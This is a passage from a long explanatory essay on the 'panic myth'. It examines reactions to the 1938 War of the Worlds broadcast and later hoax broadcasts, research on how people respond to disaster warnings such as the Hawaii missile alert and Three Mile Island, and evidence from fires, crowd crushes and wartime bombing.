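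The project needed a success. Pooley and Socolow found in the Rockefeller archives that its director, the Austrian psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld, had overspent, had finished few studies and was worried that the foundation would not renew its funding. In November he sent Cantril a memo jokingly headed "From: Orson Welles, Director of Publications". Rockefeller's education board granted $3,000 for the study within a month of the broadcast. It would have been awkward to report that hardly anything had happened, though that doesn't make the findings false.

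Lazarsfeld later called Cantril's work on the broadcast "laughable", and Stanton told a Rockefeller official that Cantril had refused to revise a "completely unsatisfactory" draft. Both men had quarrelled with Cantril over credit, so their verdicts should carry somewhat less weight. Pooley and Socolow, who had no stake in that quarrel, also conclude that Cantril exaggerated the extent of the panic. They defend much of the rest of the book, because its main subject is why listeners' reactions differed so much.

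### Who checked and who did not

The most durable finding concerns how listeners checked whether the broadcast was real. It began with Herta Herzog, a researcher on the project who was then married to Lazarsfeld. In November 1938 she interviewed frightened listeners at length and wrote a memo on what she called "checking up". Pooley and Socolow believe she invented the concept, and they found that the book closely followed the themes of her memo.

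In October 1939 Lazarsfeld pressed Cantril to build the book around it. He wrote that he was interested in the fact that scared people had been unable or unwilling to find out whether the news was true, and not much in the panic itself. Cantril then asked for about three days of Herzog's time and promised her his admiration and "a eulogistic footnote". The title page lists her and Hazel Gaudet, another staff member, as assistants.

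Cantril sorted listeners by how they had checked whether the broadcast was real. Some could tell from the play itself that it was fiction. One man was interested in the meteor until monsters climbed out of it, when he recognised the kind of story he knew from the magazine *Amazing Stories*. Others grew suspicious and checked the broadcast against other information, most simply the radio listings in the newspaper. People in both groups soon stopped being afraid, if they had been afraid at all.

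Many of those who stayed frightened had also tried to check the report. Almost two-thirds of them had looked out of the window or gone outside, where they could learn very little about a battle in another county. They interpreted whatever they saw to fit the news. One person saw Wyoming Avenue "black with cars" and took the drivers for refugees. Another saw an empty street and decided that the Martians had destroyed the roads and held up the traffic. Cantril thought that these people already believed the report and were only checking whether the danger had reached them.

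The remaining listeners did not check. More than half of them were so frightened that they stopped listening, ran about in a frenzy or could do nothing. A student who had been writing a history essay went upstairs to her neighbour's, held on to her and kept listening, because it no longer seemed to matter when they died. Some began to pack. A few had tuned in so late that they had missed the part about the Martians. One druggist heard about gas, then heard aeroplanes, and concluded that another country was attacking.

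Among listeners who at first took the play for news, those with a college education were twice as likely to discover that it was fiction as those who had left after grade school, according to Time. Cantril attributed the difference to "critical ability", and found that worry about money, fatalism and fear of war could weaken it. Some children also showed this ability, recognising Welles's voice from *The Shadow*, a thriller serial in which he had starred.

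Cantril's explanation is partly circular. He called the frightened listeners suggestible, meaning that they had believed the play without checking it properly, and then gave suggestibility as the reason they had not checked. An interviewer can at least record education separately, and Stanton's survey covered a wider public than the Princeton interviews did. Even so, Cantril admitted that he had found no single characteristic that consistently went with fright.

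How soon frightened listeners learned that the broadcast was a play also depended a good deal on luck. When the announcer told people to evacuate, Mrs Joslin, a labourer's wife in an eastern city, called her boarder and started down the stairs with her child. Her husband turned the dial, found the other stations running as usual and called her back. Archie Burbank, who ran a filling station in Newark, also tried another station but heard nothing. He and his friends drove about looking for a cellar until one of them thought of ringing the *Newark Evening News*, after which they listened to the rest of the play and went dancing.

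Cantril hoped that the night might serve as "the prototype of any panic", but the behaviour in his best cases does not fit the strict meaning of the word. Mrs Joslin took her child with her. The Ferguson family of northern New Jersey left the house together with blankets, and a granddaughter wanted to bring the cat and the canary. In Time's review, a Princeton student driving back to college heard that everyone there was dead. Terrified, he turned round to rescue his girlfriend and covered 45 miles in 35 minutes, an average of 77 miles an hour. The interviewers had looked for the most upset people they could find, yet the people who fled in these accounts mostly took others with them.

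### Tiny panic or misled minority

In their 2013 Slate article, Pooley and Socolow called the panic so tiny as to be practically immeasurable on the night. Taken literally, this is nearly correct. About a hundred of the 5,000 households in Hooper's survey had the play on, and if one in five of those was frightened, that comes to twenty. People who acted on their fear would have been even harder to find. If 5,000 of the country's roughly 34 million households had someone who ran out, drove off or rang the police, a survey of 5,000 households would on average have found fewer than one of them.

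A national survey can fail to detect a rare reaction even when it involves a great many people, especially if they live close together. Even the lowest figure in the table, 130,000, is larger than the population of Trenton at the time. The jammed switchboards in New York and New Jersey were evidence of a local reaction that a thin national sample would have missed.

Campbell writes that most listeners, "in overwhelming numbers", were not frightened, and that there is "simply no data" for the claim that the play fooled more than a million people. The first statement is consistent with Cantril's figures, by which four in five listeners were not frightened. The second goes too far, because the Gallup poll is data, though a reader may reasonably distrust it for its poor quality.

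Schwartz concludes from the letters that the play misled many listeners but that few of them fled. This is closer to Pooley and Socolow's view than it sounds. The two accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give to fright that ended within the hour. Live Science's *Voice of Reason* takes a similar middle position, casting doubt on the figure of a million frightened listeners but accepting that many people were afraid.

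Eyewitness accounts do not settle how many people were frightened. One woman said she had seen people running down the street screaming, and another said her town had emptied at once, but UW–Madison Communication Arts notes that such accounts were often exaggerated. George Orwell, in his review of Cantril's book (archived by the Orwell Society), rightly thought exact figures "unobtainable". The evidence fits a few hundred thousand frightened people better than a million or a handful. It is plausible that several thousand people took some action, but there is less evidence for that.

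The claim that a warned public panics is best tested on the listeners who believed the broadcast. Most of the audience knew that it was a play, and their calm does not show how they would have taken a real warning. By Cantril's figures, there were 1.7 million believers, and his "several thousand" includes people who telephoned and families who left together. Even if the audience was less than half as large as he thought, very few believers panicked in the strict sense of fleeing without regard for others. However, many believers lived far from New Jersey and had little reason to run from an invasion several states away.

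### Broadcasts after 1938

Other stations later aired their own versions. One broadcast from Santiago, Chile, in 1944 had some effect on its audience, but *The War of the Worlds in Ecuador* ranks it well below a later broadcast in Quito for deaths and destruction. Without a survey of the Chilean listeners, we cannot tell what share of them were frightened.

People died on the night of the Quito broadcast, 12 February 1949, which makes it the strongest case for the view that alarming news can kill. Leonardo Páez, the artistic director of Radio Quito, adapted Welles's script with Eduardo Alcaraz, a Chilean whose real name was Alfredo Vergara Morales. They used Ecuadorian place names and set the Martian landing at Cotocollao, just north of the city. Time reported that people rushed half-dressed into the streets, and that the station then began pleading with them that it was only a story.

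The killings came after the panic. According to Time, the crowd stormed the station when it learned that the broadcast was fiction. The crowd set fire to the building, which the station shared with the newspaper *El Comercio*, while people were inside. The Associated Press report in the Herald-Journal, *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), describes a mob that threw petrol and burning balls of paper and took "bloody vengeance" for the panic. Soldiers used tanks and tear gas to restore order. Wyss (2021), in *‘War of the Worlds’ 1949 radio play remake had deadly results*, gives the same order of events and adds that embarrassed security forces refused or were unable to help the broadcasters.

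So the deaths came from anger at the deception, not from flight. Fear had brought people into the streets, and without it no crowd would have gathered to attack the station, but these accounts do not describe anyone trampling others while fleeing. An honest warning of a real danger would not have given the crowd the same grievance.

The number of dead is uncertain. The Associated Press and Wyss give at least six, Radiolab's *Could It Happen Again? (And Again?)* at least seven, and *The War of the Worlds in Ecuador* more than ten. *Time* gives fifteen, but the Associated Press reported fifteen injured, so *Time* may have mistaken the number of injured for the number of dead.

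It is harder to establish why Quito turned violent. Rodrigo-Mendizábal (2021), in *Los restos de la memoria*, points to the war of 1941–42, in which Peru invaded Ecuador and took territory in the Amazon. Listeners who remembered a real invasion may have been more willing to believe in another. He offers this only as a possibility and has no survey to test it. Much of his article concerns a novel that Páez published in 1982, after years in Venezuela. The novel includes the script and tells Páez's side of the story. Páez was present, but he also had good reason to want to clear his name.

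On Halloween in 1968, the station WKBW in Buffalo, New York, broadcast a modernised version of the play in which its own presenters and news reporters played themselves. The station had advertised the programme in advance, and some listeners still rang in alarm. The psychologist Richard Gerrig suggested to Radiolab that such broadcasts may have repeatedly fooled listeners because of how people naturally respond to stories. The calls show that advance notice does not reach everyone, but nobody seems to have measured how many listeners it missed or what they did.

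Researchers gathered better evidence in Sweden, where a radio programme in November 1973 reported a fictional accident at Barsebäck, a nuclear power station under construction in the south of the country. A radioactive release is a far more believable danger than a Martian invasion, and people living nearby had good reason to care. The press reported widespread panic. The sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed people in the region and found no sign of the mass flight that the papers had described. Some listeners had misunderstood the programme and been frightened, but few had done anything as a result, and those who had mostly did things such as contacting family or neighbours.

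## How people respond to warnings

Most people who hear of a danger first check whether it is real, as did the Swedish listeners who contacted family or neighbours after the fictional accident at Barsebäck. Social scientists have studied responses to real warnings since the 1950s and have found that people usually go through several steps between hearing a warning and acting on it, and can stop at any of them.

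### From hearing to acting

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. According to the review, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it concerns them, choose what to do and then do it, checking the information along the way. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes much the same sequence as a series of questions. People ask whether the threat is real, whether they need protection, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to do it now. If they can't answer one question, they usually look for more information before going on to the next.

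Some people never hear the warning. Sorenson and Mileti (1988), in *Warning and evacuation*, found that emergency services can usually warn a population in about three to four hours. That is too slow for a tornado or a flash flood, unless the area has special equipment such as radios that switch themselves on. Before a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, many residents missed the warnings on an English-language radio station because they listened to Spanish-language stations. Friends and relatives pass warnings on, so people with many local connections are more likely to hear one than people who are away from home.

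People may understand the same warning differently. When they hear a flood warning, one person pictures a wall of water and another pictures a wet street. Some people take a 50 per cent chance as near certainty, while others think it means the event is unlikely. Technical terms such as "millirem", a unit of radiation dose, mean nothing to many listeners. Few people remember what the different siren patterns mean.

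Another obstacle is that people tend to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary. Even those who believe a flood is coming may think it will miss them. Lindell and Perry note that many people are poor at judging whether their home is in a risk area.

People may check a warning at any of these points. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that checking is most people's first response, and perhaps their second and third. People ring relatives, look outside, turn on the television and ask what the neighbours are going to do. Disaster researchers call this milling. It helps people understand a warning, believe it and see that it applies to them, so more of them may eventually act on it.

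But checking takes time. If officials don't say where the danger is or what to do about it, people have to find out for themselves, often over jammed telephone lines. Lindell and Perry warn that people can go back and forth between seeking information and thinking it over until it is too late to act. People check less when officials give a detailed warning and repeat it often.

People who accept that they are in danger still need to know what would help. Lindell and Perry give the example of notices to boil drinking water when it is contaminated. These notices often leave out whether residents also need to boil water for brushing teeth, washing vegetables or making ice. They also often leave out the option of using bottled water instead of boiling.

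Even people who have firmly decided to leave may not do so. A family may have no car, or one parent may have taken the car to work. Parents who are apart from their children seldom leave until they have found them or agreed on a place to meet, and a missing pet can delay a household. Others could go but put it off because leaving costs money and disrupts their lives. Many people under hurricane warnings wait until the last minute, forgetting that bad weather and heavy traffic will slow them down.

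Delay and inaction are the most common failures partly because responding to a warning takes so many steps. If nine people in ten got past each of six steps, only about 53 per cent would act (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These figures are invented, and the real steps are not independent, but the example shows how small losses at each step add up. Carrying on as before also requires no decision, so a person who is still waiting for better information when the flood arrives ends up in the same position as someone who chose to stay.

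The order of the steps is not fixed. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates for a chance to skip school and an older woman who goes only because her daughter insists. Harry Truman, who ran a lodge near Mount St Helens in Washington State, believed that the volcano would erupt and still refused to leave. Mileti and Sorensen acknowledge that no single study had tested their whole model. Most of the research consists of simple correlations, which are better evidence that each step matters than that people take the steps in this order.

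### Smoke in a waiting room

One thing people check is how others are behaving, and this can mislead them. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others each sat with two confederates, whom the experimenters had told to notice the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. The experimenters ended each session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

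| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 per cent |
| Three students | 38 per cent of groups (three of eight) |
| One student with two passive confederates | 10 per cent (one of ten) |

If each student in the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students on their own noticed the smoke after about five seconds, but in groups nobody noticed it for more than twenty seconds. Within four minutes, 75 per cent of the lone students had reported it, compared with 12 per cent of the groups.

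The students who stayed put did so because they thought there was no emergency, not because they were indifferent to danger. Afterwards they explained the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Each had looked at the others and taken their apparent calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A whole group can make this mistake at once, because people who are privately worried look calm to one another.

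The experiment was small, and its participants may have trusted the university to keep them safe. The podcast Skeptoid contrasts it with a study of real public conflicts recorded on video, in which bystanders usually stepped in and help was more likely when more people were present. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a psychology textbook, describes what appears to be the same study and says it covered three countries, including South Africa. These results contradict Latané and Darley less than they seem to, because bystanders can recognize a fight, whereas the students did not know what the smoke meant. A calm crowd is most likely to delay people when the danger is ambiguous, as it often is early in a disaster.

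### The false missile alert in Hawaii

A false alarm in Hawaii tested how people respond to a much clearer warning. At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, the state's Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to mobile phones: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The alert also went out on television and radio. Many people had reason to think a missile might be coming, because the United States and North Korea had been exchanging threats and Hawaii had begun monthly drills of its warning system.

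Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust* reports that by 8:19 Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress for Hawaii, had tweeted that the missile alert was false. Hawaii's emergency management agency tweeted the same a minute later, but didn't send a correction to phones until 38 minutes after the alert. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) reports that local officials believed they needed federal approval to cancel the alert.

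Accounts differ on why Hawaii's false missile alert was sent. *When Hawaii Ducked and Covered*, published by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says an emergency worker chose the wrong menu option during a drill. Live Science's *Hawaii's False Missile Alert Shows Americans Have No Idea What to Do* says the operator had just come on shift, did not realise a drill was under way and sent the alert believing the attack was real.

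NTI writes that "panic ensued", and that people shared final words with loved ones. Saying goodbye to one's family is close to the opposite of panic in the strict sense. Gissing and Avci provide better evidence. They collected online news interviews with 207 people who had received the alert, and counted 136 of them, about two-thirds, as taking protective action. Of the 207, 43 tried to shelter in the building they were already in, 15 tried to leave one building for a safer place and 12 left open ground. The count of 136 is generous, since it also appears to include 22 people who rang or texted others to express their feelings.

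Sixteen people did nothing. Seven of them thought nothing could be done, and four doubted the alert because they had heard no sirens. Another 18 people said they had not known what to do.

To check the warning, 26 people used social media, 16 searched websites, 16 listened for sirens, 15 contacted other people, 11 watched television and three called the authorities. Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 people may not have checked. That is a large number if checking is the usual first response, but it fits Lindell and Perry's view that people look for information when they think they have time, since a real missile would have arrived within about 15 minutes. The estimate is also rough, because a reporter may not have mentioned that someone turned on the television.

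When asked how they had felt, 51 people described fear, 21 said they had panicked and 13 said they had been calm. Some had seen others crying or running. Running for shelter was a sensible way to follow the official advice, though it would have looked like panic on film.

The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey of island residents that reached a similar conclusion. It found that people looked for information to confirm the risk and decide what to do, rather than panicking. BBC Science Focus' *Missile threat?* reports that 16 per cent of the respondents saw Gabbard's correction and retweeted it. The share in the general population was probably lower, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email. The false warning harmed even people who behaved sensibly. Some respondents had resigned themselves to dying, and some described lasting symptoms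 of traumatic stress.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat*, sorted 14,530 original tweets for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Of these, 5,880 were posted before the correction and 8,650 afterwards. In the earlier tweets, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was genuine and expressed fear. In the later ones, they criticised the authorities, said they had not known how to protect themselves and expressed mistrust of future alerts.

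All three studies could easily miss the worst behaviour, because people who shoved strangers aside or left a companion behind are unlikely to tell a reporter, admit it in a survey or tweet about it. *Ballistic missile threat inbound this is not a drill* cites a *New York Times* report of people crowding the highways as they rushed to shelters. It also quotes a state legislator, Matthew LoPresti, who sat in a bathtub with his children and prayed. The evidence shows that panic was not the usual response to an explicit warning of nuclear attack, but it does not rule out that some people panicked.

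### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. Two days later Governor Dick Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, and then advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. Far more people left than this advice covered. Geographers later called such extra departures an "evacuation shadow".

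The advice was difficult to follow exactly. A three-year-old cannot leave alone, and families prefer to leave together, as most did in the Denver evacuation of 1965. If the advice covers only a toddler, both parents and an older sister may well leave too. Parents could also reasonably wonder why the air was dangerous for a four-year-old but not for a seven-year-old, or why the danger ended at five miles.

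Residents had little means of checking the danger themselves, because radiation has no smell or colour and official statements conflicted. The company that ran the plant had already played down the accident. According to Mileti and Sorensen, Thornburgh's advice was partly a response to outside pressure to show control and leadership. For people with a car and relatives to stay with, leaving early was a fairly easy precaution, and it spared them from leaving later in a crowd if things got worse.

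Leaving with one's family after officials have contradicted themselves is ordinary flight by Quarantelli and Dynes's definition, and it looks more like a reasonable response to poor information than panic. Later estimates of the public's radiation doses were very low, so most of the people who left gained little for their health, and unnecessary traffic can slow down those in real danger. These are fair objections to the scale of the evacuation, but the residents did not have the later estimates, and the number who left is not evidence of how they treated one another on the way.

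### When false alarms reduce response

People who remember warnings that came to nothing may ignore the next one. Officials often give this "cry wolf" effect as a reason for waiting until they are certain. Mileti and Sorensen list it among the myths about warnings, but they accept that false alarms weaken later responses when they are frequent, unexplained and expensive to act on. They argue that an explained false alarm may even help, because it teaches people about the hazard.

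Their main example is hurricane evacuation warnings, for which they give a false-alarm rate of 70 per cent. They say that people on the coast are willing to leave needlessly that often to avoid staying when a storm does hit. This is evidence that people tolerate false alarms, but it doesn't show that false alarms have no effect. Testing that would require comparing evacuation rates in places that have had many false alarms with those in similar places that have had few.

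In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties in American areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratio varied, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries. The comparison allowed for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit.

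Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries but not how people responded to warnings. The most likely explanation is that people who had experienced many false alarms were slower to take shelter, but the casualty figures cannot confirm this. Even so, the effect on casualties is too large to dismiss the cry-wolf problem as a myth.

People seem to tire of tornado warnings sooner than hurricane warnings, even though sheltering from a tornado may take half an hour in a cellar, while evacuating for a hurricane can take days and mean paying for a hotel. One possible reason is that people can watch on television as a hurricane turns away, and can see why the forecasters worried. Tornadoes are harder to follow. Forecasters can't predict a tornado's exact path, so they warn a large area in which most houses will escape damage. Even when a tornado comes, most of the people who took shelter may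 not see it.

Issuing fewer warnings would not solve the problem by itself, because forecasters who warn only when they are surer will have fewer false alarms but will also miss more tornadoes or warn of them later. Explaining each miss and correcting errors quickly do not have these drawbacks. After the missile alert, Hawaii's agency required two people to approve every test and alarm and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds.

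### What a good warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen found that people are more likely to take protective action when a warning comes from sources they trust and is specific about the danger, the place, the time and what to do. A warning that a dam may break is too vague unless it also tells residents how high and how fast the water will come, which streets it will reach and when they must leave. People also differ on what counts as "high ground", so Mileti and Sorensen suggest telling them to go somewhere specific, such as "higher than the top of City Hall".

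The advice also has to make sense to people, because they rarely follow instructions blindly. An order to close the windows is more convincing if they know that the danger is in the air. Lindell and Perry found that beliefs about a protective action, such as whether it works, sometimes predict behaviour better than beliefs about the danger do. Such beliefs also matter in how people respond to frightening messages in general. People outside the danger area need an explanation too, including why they are safe where they are. Residents who lived just beyond the five-mile line around Three Mile Island would have benefited from one.

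No single source convinces everybody, so Mileti and Sorensen recommend that officials, scientists and a familiar body such as the Red Cross give the same message together and repeat it. Officials can admit uncertainty and still give firm advice, for example by saying that nobody knows whether there is a bomb in the building but everyone should leave now. If they later change the advice, they should explain what has changed and why. Long messages do little harm, because people in danger want details and will look elsewhere for whatever officials leave out.

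The Hawaii alert met only some of these standards. It named the danger and told people to take shelter, but it did not include the time of impact, who had sent it or the kind of building to shelter in. Eighteen people in Gissing and Avci's sample said they had not known where to shelter.

These recommendations come mostly from comparing people who happened to receive different warnings, so part of the effect may have other causes. A town that issues detailed warnings may also have better roads and better-prepared emergency services. Mileti and Sorensen credit the low death toll of Hurricane Hugo in 1989 partly to messages that told people in each area their own risk. Thousands left, thousands sheltered at home and thousands did nothing, and most chose correctly. Better storm tracking must have helped too, since officials cannot give each town its own advice without knowing roughly where the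 storm will go.

Good warnings need not be reassuring. In *The Panic Myth, Part I*, a short article on wildfires, McCaffrey praises Australian fire services for being direct with the public. In one alert, the New South Wales fire service named the towns in the path of a fast-spreading fire, told people there it was too late to leave, and advised them to seek shelter as the fire approached.

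## When people do panic

Panic requires an unusual set of circumstances. According to Quarantelli, people must perceive a very sudden and direct threat to their lives in a confined space, believe that they can still escape by their own efforts, and expect no help from those around them. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* adds that they must also believe that their escape routes are closing fast.

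Escape has to look possible because panic, in the sense used here, is usually a form of flight. Quarantelli notes that people who know they are trapped, as in a sunken submarine or a collapsed coal mine, do not panic. All these conditions concern what people believe, so a theatregoer who wrongly thinks the only door has jammed is in the same state of mind as one who is right.

A disaster that strikes a whole town seldom meets all the conditions for panic. An earthquake is usually over before anyone can run far. In a river flood, people often have several roads out, some hours to use them and neighbours who can help. Quarantelli found that survivors tend to move towards the damage to look for relatives and friends, and that they typically make more than 90 per cent of the rescues themselves.

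This explains why panic is rare, but it also weakens the best-known evidence for its rarity. Quarantelli's nearly 700 field studies dealt largely with disasters such as floods, earthquakes and tornadoes, where by his own account the conditions for panic are usually missing. They are much weaker evidence about a packed room filling with smoke. He said panic was more likely in nightclub and hotel fires, so those fires are a fairer test.

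### Fire in a crowded building

On 28 May 1977 a fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) reconstructs the evening from police interviews and earlier investigations. Staff found the fire in an empty function room between 8:45 and 8:50 p.m. The Cabaret Room, down a long hall, held more than 1,200 people for a show, though the fire marshal had approved it for 617. The building had no sprinklers. *The Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire* (Walker, 2021) adds that staff first tried to put the fire out, and that the fire department heard of it only 10 to 15 minutes later. The first firefighters arrived at about 9:04, and two minutes later an employee, Walter Bailey, went on stage and told the audience to leave.

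The sociologist Johnson made the fire one of three case studies in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987), and Clarke retells his findings. Most of the audience queued calmly at the room's two side exits. A handful tried the front way, ran into smoke and came back. When smoke and then fire entered the room, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables and chairs. All the deaths in the room occurred near the side exits. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of them, and that more people would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

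He supports this partly by listing what the crowd did not do, such as hitting the people in front with chairs. That is a very demanding test for panic. Someone who is terrified and shoves a stranger aside to get out of the smoke is panicking even in the strict sense, and some of the pushing may have been like that. But the pushing started only when it was almost too late to get out of the room. By then the club had lost at least a quarter of an hour in which people could have walked out.

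Help from others also mattered. In a survey after the fire, 86 per cent of respondents said that an employee had helped them find the exit they used. The survey could reach only survivors, and people whom nobody helped were probably less likely to survive, so the share in the whole crowd may have been lower. Some of the help was confused. A busser told one couple in the main dining room to leave, then their server told them to sit down and later to go. Still, most respondents had not had to fend for themselves, and having to do so is one of the conditions for panic.

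At the World Trade Center in 2001 the danger was far greater, but most people below the floors the aircraft struck could still get out. Mawson cites the fire researcher Guylène Proulx's analysis of 324 survivors' accounts. In the first few minutes, 83 per cent thought the situation very serious, yet only 55 per cent left at once. Another 13 per cent stopped to collect belongings, 20 per cent secured files and searched their floors, and 8 per cent at first decided to stay. Many said the others had been calm and helpful.

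A few survivors described trampling, though Clarke considers such reports unusual. He adds that almost everyone below the struck floors survived. People above those floors had much less chance of escape, and few lived to describe it. Most accounts therefore come from the lower floors, where Quarantelli would least expect panic.

A fire at Summerland, a holiday complex on the Isle of Man, came closer to meeting his conditions. About 3,000 people were there and 50 died. The psychologist Jonathan Sime, whose work Mawson describes, studied accounts from 500 survivors. About half of those who were apart from their family or friends when the fire began still got out with the whole group, and 73 per cent got out with at least one member of it. This suggests that people don't think only of themselves when their escape routes are closing, since families would then have scattered.

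Staying together could delay escape. In one of Summerland's bars, all 13 people who died had been with their group when they learned of the fire, and Sime concluded that the groups had left too late. People there who had become separated from their companions left sooner, and none of them was seriously injured. The numbers are small, but they suggest that waiting for one another, which is almost the opposite of panicking, can be dangerous.

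Mawson attributes such behaviour to attachment. He argues that people in danger seek out familiar people and places, and that they are less frightened when they are with people they know. On this view, their behaviour depends on who is with them as well as on how bad the threat is.

| Danger | With familiar people | Alone or among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | People stay and draw closer together | Orderly departure, as when visitors go home |
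| Severe | People usually stay close together, and sometimes leave as a group | Intense flight, of the kind often called mass panic |

The scheme fits nightclub fires less well than Mawson suggests. He expects intense flight there because the building and most of the crowd are unfamiliar. But people go to nightclubs with spouses, friends and colleagues, and he reports that these ties strongly influenced behaviour at Beverly Hills.

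It better explains some battlefield cases that Quarantelli's conditions leave out. The American military writer S. L. A. Marshall described seven occasions in the Second World War when infantry fled although nothing blocked their retreat. Each began when one or a few men suddenly ran to the rear, usually for a good reason that the others did not know. The others may have taken the running as a sign of danger or, as Mawson prefers, feared being left behind. Either way, they were judging the situation by one another's behaviour, as the students in the smoke experiment did.

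Strangers in danger also help one another. Clarke suggests that a shared threat gives people a sense of "we-ness", and Drury and colleagues, whose research includes interviews with survivors of emergencies, report that survivors commonly act together as the first rescuers. Much of that research was about how cooperation had prevented deaths. Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Beyond ‘stampedes’* that it did not settle what happens in a crowd when many people die.

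### How a crush kills

Compressive asphyxia causes virtually all deaths in crowd disasters, according to the crowd-safety specialist John Fruin, whom Barr and colleagues cite. In a tightly packed crowd, people press against one another until some cannot expand their chests to breathe, and they can suffocate without anyone treading on them. Those at the back keep moving forward because they cannot see the trouble, and those at the front have no room to step back. Newspapers often call a deadly crush a stampede, as if frightened people had trampled one another.

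This can happen when nobody is running from anything. In December 1979 about 8,000 people were waiting outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati for a concert by the Who. After the doors opened, about 25 of them fell. According to Clarke, people nearby formed a cordon to protect them, but the pressure from behind was too strong, and eleven people died. Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, analysed interviews with concertgoers and police officers and concluded that panic had not caused the deaths. At the Love Parade festival in Germany in 2010, where 21 people died, pressure waves in the crowd lifted people off their feet, according to the events-industry site Festival Insights, and those who fell brought down others.

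Fear plays a part in some crushes. Clarke mentions a 2001 football match in Ghana where 130 people died after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000. The spectators had good reason to run, and the exits were locked. Calling this a panic draws attention away from the police and from whoever should have opened the gates.

Writers who accept that panic is rare often name Bethnal Green in east London as the exception. On 3 March 1943, 173 people died there on the stairs of an Underground station that served as an air-raid shelter. The siren sounded at 8:17 p.m., and about 1,500 people entered within ten minutes. A woman with a child fell near the foot of 19 badly lit, uneven steps that had no central handrail. The people behind fell too and blocked the stairs, while hundreds more kept trying to get in. The government inquiry held that people mistook British anti-aircraft rockets,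 fired at 8:27, for German bombs, surged forward and lost their self-control.

Barr and colleagues reread all 85 declassified transcripts from that inquiry. Only two witnesses said they had mistaken the rockets for bombs themselves. Several police officers and others said the trouble began at 8:22 or earlier, before the rockets. Most of the witnesses with the best view of the first fall did not blame a surge. Hurrying was reasonable in any case, because British aircraft had bombed Berlin two days before, people expected a reprisal, and fragments of British shells were falling into the streets. Most of the witnesses who used the shelter had gathered their families before setting out. Some people in the queue thought the staff had shut the door, as they had before, and no warden stood at the entrance to explain what was wrong.

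This is a good but inconclusive case against the inquiry's explanation. The 79 witnesses included engineers, wardens and councillors as well as shelter users, so two of them making the mistake does not show how common it was in the crowd. Survivors also had reason not to describe their own behaviour as panic. When the word came up, shelter users and the people responsible for the crowd each applied it to the other group.

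If people at the back of a crush had known what was happening at the front, fewer would have pushed on. Scientific American cites Sime's complaint that designers who regard crowds as unthinking focus more on the width of doorways than on how to inform people. The Cabaret Room needed both better exits and an earlier announcement.

### Civilians under bombing

Before 1939, British planners expected air raids to cause mass panic and huge numbers of psychiatric casualties. Neither occurred on the scale they had feared. This is the largest failed prediction of public panic, because it covered millions of people and the raids did come.

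Quarantelli's conditions may partly explain this. Londoners in the heaviest raids of 1940 and 1941 were in great danger, but they had shelters, and many went to the same one at the same hour every night with their families and neighbours. Few faced the danger alone with their escape routes closing. At Bethnal Green, people had given up that routine during a long lull, and on the night of the disaster they all arrived at once.

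Mawson's evidence from the war supports this. Children in London who were with a parent during raids showed no particular signs of distress, even when they saw extremely violent scenes. Serious disturbances appeared in children who were separated from their parents when a raid came. Many families had refused to send their children to the countryside, which hampered the government's evacuation scheme. Keeping children at home exposed them to bombs, so these parents were not necessarily right, but the families stayed together rather than scattering.

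Germany and Japan were bombed more heavily. According to Clarke, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey recorded terror and anguish there but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo. Mawson cites the same survey for accounts of hysteria and mass flight after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he argues that most survivors left calmly and tried to get home. Quarantelli's conditions would predict the flight in Tokyo, since a firestorm can cut off one street after another while people are still looking for a way out.

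### Harm without panic

Critics can fairly reply that researchers find so little panic partly because they define it narrowly. If panic meant any frightened rush, the last minutes in the Cabaret Room would count. Mawson calls the decision to label flight as panic arbitrary. He is criticizing people who use the word too freely, but his point applies equally to those who avoid it. The man who jumped over a table had a reason, and so does nearly everyone who runs from a fire. If having a reason rules out panic, nothing a crowd does could show that it panicked.

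Asking whether people disregarded one another avoids this problem. But few people can see much through the smoke of a fire, and researchers can't interview those who died, so studies of building fires have probably missed some panic. They have also found a great deal of mutual help, much of it from people who had good reason to think only of themselves.

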